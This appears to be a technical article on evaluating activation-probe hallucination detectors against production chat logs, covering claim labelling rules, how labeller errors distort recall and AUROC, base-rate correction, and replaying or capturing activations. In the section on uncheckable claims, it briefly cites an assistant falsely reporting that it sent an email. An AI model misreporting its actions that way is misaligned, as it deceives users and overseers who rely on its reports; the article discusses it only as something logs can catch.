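5. Send doubtful cases and disagreements to a second person.

Suppose a user asked about Scotland's Forth Bridge in May 2024, and the assistant's answer made the five statements below.

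| Statement | What the checker finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a magnificent sight | An opinion | Not checkable |
| Thomas Bouch designed it | John Fowler and Benjamin Baker did | Contradicted |
| It opened in 1890 | Reliable pages agree | Supported |
| It is Scotland's newest World Heritage Site | True in May 2024, but the Flow Country joined the list that July | Supported |
| A riveter named Angus Muir described the work in letters | No trace of the riveter or the letters | Unverifiable |

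The claim about Bouch is a good one for a second person to check. Bouch did design a bridge for the same crossing, but its backers abandoned the plan after his Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879. A hurried checker could find a page that connects Bouch with a Forth bridge and mark the claim as supported.

If the detector scores whole answers, this answer counts as hallucinated because one of its claims is contradicted. If it scores entities, "Thomas Bouch" is hallucinated, "1890" is sound and "Angus Muir" is undecided. Bouch was a real engineer, so the checker has to check that the name is right in this sentence, not just that he existed.

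Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, followed a similar procedure on a larger scale. They collected 170 answers by eleven language models to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from them. If one annotator found evidence and the others found none, the study used the label based on evidence. If one annotator's evidence supported the claim and another's contradicted it, the study used the majority label. These rules settled 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. Preferring the label based on evidence is reasonable because failing to find evidence proves little, but it also lets one annotator who misreads a page overrule two colleagues.

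The three annotators spent a combined nine minutes on each claim, which cost about $7.50. The answers contained 11 claims on average, so checking 2,000 answers this way would cost around $170,000.

The evaluator should also decide in advance which sources are acceptable, because this choice can change the labels a great deal. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked claims from model-written biographies by web search and then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia alone, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

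### Cases that need a rule

Many logged answers don't fit the three labels neatly. The evaluator needs a written rule for each type of exception before labelling starts, since a rule made up afterwards can favour the detector.

**Fiction** normally counts as sound, and stories should stay in the sample if the detector will run on them. If the user asked for a historically accurate story, though, labellers can check the dates of real battles.

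Opinions are often hard to separate from facts. Under Niwa and colleagues' guidelines, a claim that a government spends "a large budget" on scholarships can't be checked unless the answer gives the amount. The researchers also set aside hypothetical statements and the model's remarks about its own abilities. In total, 9% of the claims were uncheckable. A log evaluator may want to keep some of the model's remarks about its abilities, since the log can disprove, for example, an assistant's false report that it sent an email.

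Private facts have to come from earlier turns of the conversation or from other sources the assistant could use, such as stored memories or a calendar. The checker needs access to all of these sources. If an answer gives the date of a user's wedding and none of them contains it, the date is unsupported.

When an attachment is missing, nobody can tell whether a summary of it is faithful. The checker can still test claims about the outside world and should mark the rest as unverifiable for lack of the source. The checker should not label the summary sound just because it reads well, or hallucinated just because the source is missing.

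**False premises** make the two halves of the definition of hallucination conflict. If a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, an answer that explains why is consistent with the conversation but false, because he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. The simplest rule is to check claims about the world against the facts, whoever introduced them. But if the user asks the model to shorten an essay containing that error, the model's task is to stay faithful to the essay, so a shortened version that keeps the error is not a hallucination.

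Labels for **facts that change** need a reference date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they recorded a date with every label. In a log, the natural date is the day the model answered. If an assistant names someone as chief executive who left the month before, the answer is false, even if it was right when the model's training data ended. A probe may well miss this kind of error, because the model's activations may contain no sign of doubt. Tagging outdated facts separately would show how much they lower the probe's recall.

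Studies disagree about how to label **refusals**. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, whereas *CHORD* (2026), another study of hallucination detectors, counted them as sound. Under the definition used here, "I don't know" is sound because it asserts nothing false. A detector that gives high scores whenever the model lacks knowledge would look better if refusals were labelled as hallucinations than if they were labelled as sound.

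### The labelling pipeline of Obeso and colleagues

Obeso and colleagues automated most of these steps. They gave each prompt and answer to Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with access to web search. Claude copied the entities word for word, looked for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To be supported, an entity had to be both real and correct in its context. Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so the researchers discarded any entity they couldn't match to the original.

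The labels were checked in three ways. In the first check, a person looked up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's labels and reached the same label for 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. This check also can't detect errors that Claude never extracted.

The second check used Wikipedia passages that a language model had rewritten in a conversational style, inserting errors such as wrong dates. Claude found 729 of the 904 inserted errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text. It correctly labelled every entity it extracted that overlapped with an inserted error, and missed the other 175 errors because it never extracted them. A second extraction pass might therefore help more than a better fact-checker.

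For the third check, Obeso and colleagues had a larger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers, which raised the probes' AUROC by about 0.01. The result evidently depends little on which of the two models labels the answers. But both come from the same company and worked from the same instructions, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

The most consequential choice is how to treat the third label, "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues told Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose this label if it couldn't confirm them, then counted those entities as hallucinated. This suits an answer about a famous court case, where a name that can't be found on the web is probably invented. A production log contains far more names of small firms, local officials, colleagues and relatives. Many of these are real but impossible to find, and the pipeline would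 label all of those as hallucinated.

In Niwa and colleagues' data, this choice can more than double the measured hallucination rate. Their annotators found that the evidence supported 929 claims, contradicted 250 and didn't settle 559. The rate is 21% if the unsettled claims are excluded and 47% if they are counted as hallucinated.

The false positive rate on a log is therefore probably higher than 15.8%. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that text from Wikipedia is probably easier to verify than a model's own errors, and Wikipedia rarely covers private individuals, such as someone's accountant.

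### How accurate language models are as labellers

The published accuracy of language models as labellers varies widely, largely because the tasks differ. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4's labels matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that three language models agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of about a hundred claims. They agreed less consistently with a second annotator. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because the model applied a stricter rule against overstatement.

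Open-ended fact-checking is harder. Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore, an automatic system that extracts claims and compares them with search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved evidence the same label as a false one, a bias similar to the one in Obeso and colleagues' audit. The two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, so human labels are imperfect too.

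Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the page that had settled each claim and asked for one of three labels. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the correct label about three quarters of the time. All six models did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. Users probably care most about the direct answers, but an average over all claims hides the models' lower accuracy on them.

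Seeing the whole answer can also mislead a labeller. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and full answer, one open model, LLM-jp-4, went from labelling 54% of the claims as supported to 93%, even though it was told to judge only the claim. All four open models they tested had this problem, while the two commercial models' labels changed little. An evaluator can avoid most of it by rewriting each claim so that it makes sense on its own ("The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" instead of "It opened in 1890").

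When one label dominates, high raw agreement is weak evidence that a labeller is reliable, just as high accuracy is weak evidence that a detector is. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people reviewed a language model's verdicts and accepted 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. But the third reviewer's few objections matched those of the other two barely more than chance would predict, and the paper describes the review as only a limited check. A more useful audit reports the labeller's recall and false positive rate separately.

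### How labels change the ranking of detectors

A poor labelling method can change which detector appears to be best. Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on answers that the open model Mistral-7B gave to questions people had typed into Google. They labelled the answers twice, first marking an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with the reference answer, and then having GPT-4o-mini judge whether it was correct. The table shows four of the detectors.

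| Detector | AUROC with word-overlap labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (a measure of how varied the activations are) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore (compares activations across repeated answers) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity (the model's confidence in its words) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first. Perplexity's score fell by 31%. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the fall by the lower score instead of the original one.

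*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why such rankings change. Label errors unrelated to the detector's scores pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method. If the same factor influences both the labels and the scores, some detectors gain an unfair advantage.

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length can affect both the labels and the detector scores. Word-overlap measures tend to mark long answers as wrong, and some detectors give long answers high scores. Counting the words in an answer was a competitive detector with word-overlap labels, but it came last with language-model labels. They also warn against using the same model as both labeller and detector, because its mistakes would then affect both the labels and the scores.

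### What label errors do at a low base rate

Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 entities, of which 50 are hallucinated, using a labeller with the error rates from Obeso and colleagues' Wikipedia audit. For simplicity, hallucinations that the labeller misses count as sound.

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Actually sound | 150 | 800 | 950 |
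| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The labeller marks 190 entities as hallucinated, but only 40 of them are. A detector that catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound entities will flag 28 of those 40 and, if its errors are independent of the labeller's, 15 of the other 150. Its recall then appears to be 43 out of 190, or 23%, instead of 70%, because the 135 sound entities it correctly leaves unflagged count as misses.

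Wrong labels also distort its other scores. An AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.58. Precision would appear as 33% instead of the true 27%, because some of the correct answers it flags are mislabelled as hallucinations.

The same labeller's errors distort measured recall far less on a balanced test set. If half the entities were hallucinated, the detector's recall would appear to be 60%. A labelling pipeline that worked well enough on answers to prompts designed to provoke errors may therefore be unusable on ordinary traffic.

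The easiest remedy is to have people recheck the 190 entities that the labeller marked as hallucinated. This removes most of the 150 wrong labels with about a fifth of the work of checking all 1,000. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the other 810, the only way to find out what the labeller missed.

### When the detector and the labeller make the same mistakes

The labeller's and detector's errors often aren't independent. A search engine may find nothing for an obscure but real name, and the same name may produce activations that a probe associates with missing knowledge. Suppose the detector still wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound entities, but 90 of those are among the 150 that the labeller mislabelled. The detector's precision then appears to be 91% when it is 27%, and its false positive rate appears to be 1.5% when it is 10%.

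When the labeller and the detector miss the same hallucinations, the detector's measured recall is too high. If the labeller flags no sound entities but misses ten of the 50 hallucinations, and the detector misses the same ten, the detector's 35 catches are divided by 40 known hallucinations instead of 50. Its recall then appears to be 88% instead of 70%.

Medical researchers face this problem when they have to evaluate a test against an imperfect reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through a case in which the reference finds only half of the patients with the disease but never gives a false positive. A new test with a true recall of 80% has a measured recall of 80% if its misses are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease.

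Obeso and colleagues' results may contain some of this inflation. On Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe and their probe with adapters scored 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact. Suppose 23% of the entities were hallucinated, as in Prasad and colleagues' data, and the labels had the audit's error rates. If the errors were independent, even a perfect detector would have scored only about 0.80, because many of the entities labelled as hallucinated would actually be sound, and the detector could not distinguish them from the other sound ones.

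One possible explanation is that the test answers contained many more hallucinations than that, and another is that the labels were better than the audit suggests. But the same pipeline also labelled the probe's training data, so the probe could easily have learned the labeller's biases, including its tendency to flag obscure names. Checking a few hundred test entities by hand, chosen at random from both the flagged and unflagged ones, would show how much of the score depends on these biases.

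### Correcting the base rate

If the evaluator knows how often the labeller errs, simple algebra can recover the base rate. Let q be the share of entities labelled hallucinated, r the labeller's recall, f its false positive rate and π the true base rate. Then

q = rπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example,

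π = (0.190 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158) = 0.05.

The answer is right because the example assumes that the error rates are known exactly. With the same 190 labels, small changes in the assumed false positive rate have large effects:

| Assumed false positive rate of the labeller | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 12% | 10.2% |
| 14.8% | 6.4% |
| 15.8% | 4.9% |
| 16.8% | 3.4% |
| 19% | 0% |
| 20% | −1.7% |

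The labeller's recall affects the estimated base rate much less than its false positive rate does. Assuming a recall of 70% instead of 80.6% gives a base rate of 5.9%, and assuming 90% gives 4.3%. At a base rate of 5%, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate has 19 times the effect of the same error in recall, because there are 19 sound entities for every hallucinated one.

An evaluator who uses the correction should therefore audit mostly sound entities, and many of them. If the 15.8% came from 200 sound entities, its margin of error would be about five percentage points, and the corrected base rate could be anything from zero to about 12%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,000 sound entities, and an evaluator willing to audit that many might as well label a random sample by hand.

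*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the same difficulty. In a study of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be 0% or 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

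The labeller's error rates also have to apply to the new data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the correction still works when the audit sample and the test sample contain different shares of correct answers, as long as the labeller's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a labeller's error rates can change considerably depending on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler measured a labeller's quality as its recall minus its false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect labeller. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, it scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. Obeso and colleagues' pipeline scores 0.65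 by this measure on the rewritten Wikipedia text, but nobody has measured it on a chatbot's log.

In principle, the formula can also correct an estimate of a detector's recall. The evaluator applies it separately to flagged and unflagged entities. In the independent example, this gives 35 hallucinations among the 130 flagged entities and 15 among the 870 unflagged ones, so recall is correctly estimated at 70%. This works only if the labeller is equally accurate in both groups. In the example with shared false alarms it is not, and the formula implies that 116% of the flagged entities are hallucinated.

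Milder violations are harder to notice because they produce wrong but plausible figures, rather than impossible ones like that one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several correction methods in simulations and found that all did poorly when the test and the reference shared errors.

*From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of fault detection in industrial machines, assumes different reviewer error rates for easy and hard groups of alarms. Reviewers had a false positive rate of 58% on a blind test of the hardest cases, while the study assumes 5% to 10% for the easy groups. Flagged entities may likewise be harder to label than unflagged ones, so an evaluator should audit the labeller in both groups. Methods that combine a large set of machine labels with a smaller set of human labels rely on such audits.

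### Why labellers should not see the detector's scores

A labeller who knows that the detector flagged a name will probably search longer for a problem with it, and may accept the flag when the evidence is unclear. In the running example, the detector flags 35 hallucinated and 95 sound entities. If labellers mark 20 of those 95 as hallucinated, the detector's recall appears to rise from 70% to 79%, and its precision from 27% to 42%.

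Medical guidelines call this review bias. Under *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should report whether the people who set the reference diagnosis could see the AI system's output. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled answers by hand without seeing the automatic scores or model names.

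The evaluator should mix flagged and unflagged answers in random order and hide why each was selected. Otherwise, a labeller who receives a batch of user complaints will expect errors. The user's later messages are harder to handle because they can bias the labeller but may also contain the only evidence of whether the answer was correct, as with the user who had felt an earthquake. The labeller can first judge the answer using only the conversation up to that point, then read the later messages and record any change to the label.

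### What to do with unverifiable cases

Dropping the entities that evaluators can't verify is a form of selection. Searches for invented people and books often find nothing, so many of the dropped entities will be hallucinations, perhaps ones that a probe detects easily. Many others will be real but obscure, and these may cause a large share of the probe's false alarms.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 entities are unverifiable. Of these, 20 are hallucinated, and the detector flags 19 of them. The other 180 are sound, and it flags 59. Among the 800 verifiable entities, it flags 16 of 30 hallucinated ones and 36 of 770 sound ones. Its results depend on what the evaluator does with the 200:

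| Treatment of unverifiable entities | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for all of them | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| Drop them | 4% | 53% | 5% |
| Count them as hallucinated | 23% | 41% | 5% |
| Count them as sound | 3% | 53% | 12% |

None of the three shortcuts gives a recall close to the correct value. Counting the unverifiable entities as hallucinated, as Obeso and colleagues did, also makes the base rate more than four times too high.

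The best approach is to take a random sample of the unverifiable entities and try harder to verify them, for example by asking a specialist, searching paid archives or, where privacy rules allow, contacting the user. The results can then represent the rest. For entities that remain unresolved, the evaluator can report the detector's scores under each treatment and the number of entities involved. Medical researchers are also supposed to explain how they handled such results, but according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, fewer than 20% of 114 studies of diagnostic accuracy in one radiology journal did so.

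## Recovering the activations behind a logged answer

Since production logs usually lack activations, an evaluator has to get them in one of three ways.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Labels | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live capture | Saves activations while the deployed model writes its answers | Apply to the logged answer | Future traffic |
| Replay | Runs the logged prompt and answer through the same model again | Apply to the logged answer | Past traffic, if the model and its full input still exist |
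| Regeneration | Gives the logged prompt to a current model, which writes a new answer | Needed again for each new answer | A model that has no traffic yet |

If evaluators don't have the deployed model's weights, they can run the logged text through another model instead. That tests a different detector from one that uses the deployed model's own activations.

### Why replay works

In nearly all chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. When generating an answer, the model computes each token's activations and uses them to pick the next token. In a replay, the evaluator feeds in the prompt and the finished answer together, and the model computes the activations for all tokens in parallel. Each token gets the same activations as it did during generation, apart from small rounding differences, because later tokens can't affect it.

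Replay's parallel pass is also three to five times as fast as ordinary generation, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify that a provider ran the model it advertised. The evaluator doesn't need the original random seed or sampling settings, because those determine which tokens the model picks, and the log already contains those tokens.

### What a replay has to match

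The model must receive exactly what it received the first time:

- **Tokens.** A model can write "2002" as "20" and "02", while its tokenizer would split the same text into "200" and "2". Logging the token numbers as well as the text avoids this.
- **System prompt and chat template.** The template adds markers that show who is speaking, and some templates insert the current date.
- **Documents and tool results.** The evaluator needs the passages and search results as they were that day, in the same order and cut off at the same point.
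- **Hidden reasoning.** If the log keeps only the answer, the replayed model reads a conclusion without the steps that led to it.

The weights have to match too, including any adapters. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes detected four kinds of safety-related content, such as harmful requests and personal data. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of the tests. It fell by at least that much in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, and in 54% after fine-tuning an already quantized model. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction.

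None of Duan's probes targeted hallucinations, and the share of tests showing damage ranged from 8% for refusals to 57% for personal data. It is still risky to replay last spring's answers through this autumn's fine-tuned version, because a low score might come from the update and the evaluator would blame the probe.

Evidence conflicts on how much numerical precision affects detector performance. In Duan's tests, quantization typically lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. *Grounding Probes* reports drops of 0.02 to 0.16 from accidentally training and testing at different precisions. It doesn't specify which precisions were mixed up, so it's hard to tell why the drops were larger. Low precision can also make a run unusable. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran one 32-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, four of its layers produced invalid values, and they had to repeat the run with 8 bits.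 Recomputing activations at the precision used in deployment avoids a mismatch.

An evaluator who gets everything else right can still read the wrong vector. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, each layer of a Llama model returns two vectors, and the activation that most probes read is their sum. Software that copies only the first vector gets something quite different, as Khatri points out, and a good probe would then appear not to work.

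### Checking a replay

If the log includes the probability the model gave each token it wrote, the evaluator can compare those probabilities with the ones from the replay. Suppose the assistant correctly answered "sixty days" after reading a lease, and gave "sixty" a probability of 0.95. If the lease is missing from the replay, that probability might drop to 0.05. The probabilities of most other words in the answer would barely change, so it helps to check the largest drops as well as the average. If the logged probabilities reflect sampling settings such as temperature, the evaluator has to apply the same settings to the replay probabilities.

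Without logged probabilities, the evaluator can generate fresh answers under known settings, replay them, and measure how probable their tokens are, on average, under the model. Logged answers to similar prompts should score about the same. Karvonen and colleagues tested this measure, called cross-entropy, as a baseline. Their own method also uses the random seed, and with 300 tokens of output it detected a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly. To detect errors of this kind, cross-entropy needed roughly five to ten times as much text, which is still only a few answers.

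A more sensitive check requires the operator to store a fingerprint of each activation vector during serving. The fingerprint is the vector multiplied by a fixed random matrix, and may be only about eight numbers long. Vectors that are close together produce similar fingerprints. With such fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

The most direct check for a particular probe is to save its live scores on a few hundred answers, replay those answers, and compare the two sets of scores.

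Recomputed activations will rarely match the originals to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order changes with the hardware and the other requests being processed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact recomputation is possible, even across several types of Nvidia chip, if the operator has recorded the right details. A probe test seldom needs an exact match, because tiny differences affect only answers whose scores are very close to the threshold.

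Some models are noisier, however. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from vLLM to another standard library changed the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B about as much as storing part of its working memory at 8 bits. This model sends each token through only some of its parts, and small rounding differences can change which parts it uses. The safest way to replay such a model is in the software that served it.

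### Missing fields and selection bias

Many logged exchanges will lack something a replay needs. Dropping them can bias the sample, because they are seldom typical. Exchanges with uploaded files, web searches or long hidden reasoning have the most parts that can go missing.

Suppose a log has 100,000 answers. Of these, 70,000 are fully replayable, and 3,000 of those contain a hallucination. The other 30,000 relied on documents or tool results that the operator didn't keep, and 2,000 of those contain a hallucination. The probe catches 80% of the hallucinated answers in the replayable group but only 55% in the other group. Its recall on the whole log is 70%, as in the earlier example, but a test on only the replayable answers would give 80%. That test would also give a base rate of 4.3% instead of 5%.

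Replaying the incomplete exchanges anyway causes a different error. If the replay includes a faithful summary but not the article, every correct name in the summary may look invented, and the probe would then raise false alarms that it wouldn't have raised in the live system.

A better approach is to draw the sample before checking which exchanges are replayable, and to label all of it where the evidence allows. Labelling needs no activations, so the evaluator can still estimate how many hallucinations are in exchanges that can't be replayed. In the example, the probe catches 2,400 hallucinations in the replayable group, but it could catch anywhere from none to all of the other 2,000, so its overall recall is between 48% and 88%. That range is wide, but it shows the operator how much uncertainty the missing fields cause. The lasting solution is to start logging those fields, at least for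 a random share of traffic.

Retired models create a similar gap. If the operator has deleted an old version's weights, the evaluator has to exclude all of that version's answers from the test. This is a problem if the evaluator wants to compare periods, but not if the target is the current model.

### Saving activations during serving

Live capture avoids the matching problems, but it takes a lot of storage. Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 activation values per token at each layer, twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B. At two bytes per value, a 500-token answer takes up about 8 megabytes per layer, and 100,000 such answers take up about 0.8 terabytes. Storing all 80 layers for those answers would take about 66 terabytes. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, converts each value to four bytes, so saving the values in that form would double these figures.

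The operator can store less by averaging the activations over each answer, which reduces one layer to about 1.6 gigabytes for the whole log, but an entity probe needs the activations for individual tokens. Fingerprints of eight numbers take 0.8 gigabytes, but they only help to check a replay. Saving a finished probe's scores is enough to test that probe, but those scores can't be used to test an improved one.

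The operator can also pick 2% of requests at random as they arrive and save full activations only for those. That gives about 2,000 answers and 16 gigabytes per layer. Because the operator picks requests before users can complain about the answers, most of the answers they complain about will be missing, and the evaluator would have to replay them.

The Undercurrent library attaches small functions to the model's layers to copy the activations as each layer finishes. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix changes at every step, so the library also has to match each row of activations to its user and token. To keep the activations, an operator can write a probe that saves them instead of scoring them.

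A probe can run inline, where it can stop an answer, or in the background. An evaluator should use a probe that only observes, since the log won't contain the rest of a stopped answer. Background probes don't slow the model down, but they can lose data. Each request has a queue that holds up to 32 activations for the probe by default. If the queue is full, Undercurrent discards the oldest activation. The operator can instead have it discard new activations or make the model wait.

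Khatri tested this with a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model did and a queue of four. This setup lost 529 of 1,008 activations under the default policy and 505 when the library discarded new arrivals. Making the model wait prevented all losses but cut its speed by 53%.

These losses fall on longer answers, because every request starts with an empty queue. With the default queue and a probe half as fast as the model, losses begin at around 64 tokens. By the end of a 500-token answer, the probe has processed 250 activations and 32 are waiting, so the other 218 (44%) have been lost. Losses are probably also worse at busy times, when many probes share the same processors.

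The entity probe of Obeso and colleagues scores an entity by its highest-scoring token, so losing a token can lower the score but never raise it. Measured recall and false positive rate will therefore both be too low, mainly on long answers. In the worst case, where each error shows up in only one token, a probe that would catch 70% of hallucinations with complete data would catch about 39% of those in 500-token answers.

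Excluding the affected answers would remove mostly long ones, which would again introduce selection bias. Undercurrent counts the activations it loses, so the evaluator can find those answers and replay them. For a small random sample, making the model wait is simpler, and Khatri recommends that setting for data collection.

If the live system will also lose activations, though, the evaluator should report the probe's performance with those losses as well, because results on complete data measure how good the probe is but not how well it works in that system.

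### Writing the answers again

Williams and colleagues used regeneration to forecast rates of misbehaviour, but it can't recover the activations behind an old answer. If the old model said that the Forth Bridge opened in 1889 and the new one says 1890, the label "hallucinated" doesn't apply to the new answer, and someone has to check that answer separately.

Regenerating a logged answer can produce different text, even with the same model and its randomness turned off. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers under that setting. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a study that ran the same problems on 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens, and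 answer lengths differed by up to 9,000 tokens. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Replaying the logged text through the model involves the same rounding differences, but they can't change the text.

In a conversation, the earlier turns still contain the old model's answers, so the new model continues from text it might never have written. The user's later messages also respond to the old answer, so they can't help a checker judge the new one.

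### Reading text that another model wrote

Researchers call text on-policy if the model they are studying wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. A model's own answer is on-policy when replayed, and the activations are the same as when the model wrote it. Off-policy text may contain statements the model would rarely make. For example, a model that has learned a bridge's opening date may react strongly to a wrong date in someone else's text. The model's own errors tend to occur where it hasn't learned the correct answer, and they may be harder to detect.

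For text from similar models, the difference seems small. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters on five models and tested each probe on the other models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. When they trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own, the score differed by at most 0.02.

Language models wrote all the answers in these tests, and the same pipeline labelled them, so the results may not hold for errors that people wrote or inserted. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found a modest benefit from on-policy training for a different tool, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised the tool's score from 0.244 to 0.274.

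The results of Obeso and colleagues also suggest that one model, called an observer, can check another model's answers. Probes on larger models did better on answers from every model, and all the probes did worse on answers from larger models. One likely reason is that a small observer can't tell an obscure fact from a made-up one. On a log from a strong model, most of its false alarms might be on obscure facts.

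### How well observers work

In *Grounding Probes*, the observer processes the supplied documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating any text. The probe averages the activations over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers, and passes those to a linear classifier. The probe was trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth.

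On 2,700 test answers from six models, AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers directly whether an answer was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, though this comparison used just one prompt.

The overall figure is somewhat inflated, because the six models hallucinate at very different rates and an observer can raise its score by recognising the weaker ones. Within single models, the largest observer scored between 0.81 on GPT-4's answers and 0.92 on Llama-2-13B's, with an average of 0.86. An operator with one deployed model can expect a score in that range at best. Removing one model's answers from the training data changed the score on that model by no more than about 0.02 to 0.03 in either direction.

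The design shortens inputs longer than 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end, where the answer is. No RAGTruth test example was that long, but many logged exchanges are, so the probe could lose part or all of the answer it is supposed to check.

The paper describes the approach as new, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already trained probes on an observer model to detect contextual hallucinations. Its results varied widely by test set. With Gemma-2-9B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.98 on news summaries but only about 0.70 on a set of artificial contradictions.

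*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) compares observers' activations with those of the model that wrote the answer, which *Grounding Probes* doesn't do. Its task is also harder, because the classifier has to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On answers from Mistral-7B, random guessing would score 0.005. The best classifier scored 0.221 on Mistral's own activations and 0.242 on those of SmolLM2, an observer with about a quarter as many parameters.

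This is weak evidence that observers are better. The test data contained only 57 such tokens, Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier once, and two of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's own activations. The results do suggest, though, that an observer needn't be much worse.

They also describe a step that any observer test needs. They mark each hallucination by its character positions and find the matching tokens for each model, because models split text into tokens differently. An evaluator can then reuse one set of labels for several observers.

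An observer makes it possible to test a detector on WildChat's GPT-4 answers, or on a log whose model no longer exists. The result is valid for an operator who plans to use that same observer in production. It can't replace a test of a probe on the deployed model's own activations, because the observer-based detector and the probe may miss different hallucinations.

### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

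The scores in *Grounding Probes* are hard to reconcile with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusion that no detector beats chance on RAGTruth. The table compares the observers with the DRIFT probe.

| | Grounding Probes | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose activations the probe reads | Four observers, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Who wrote the answers | RAGTruth's six original models | Unclear |
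| Training answers | 15,090 | 400 |
| Test answers | 2,700 | 100 |
| Numbers per answer in the classifier | 512 | 49,164 |
| AUROC | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.47 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. With 100 test answers, DRIFT's score has a margin of error of about 0.12, and even the top of that range is far below 0.88.

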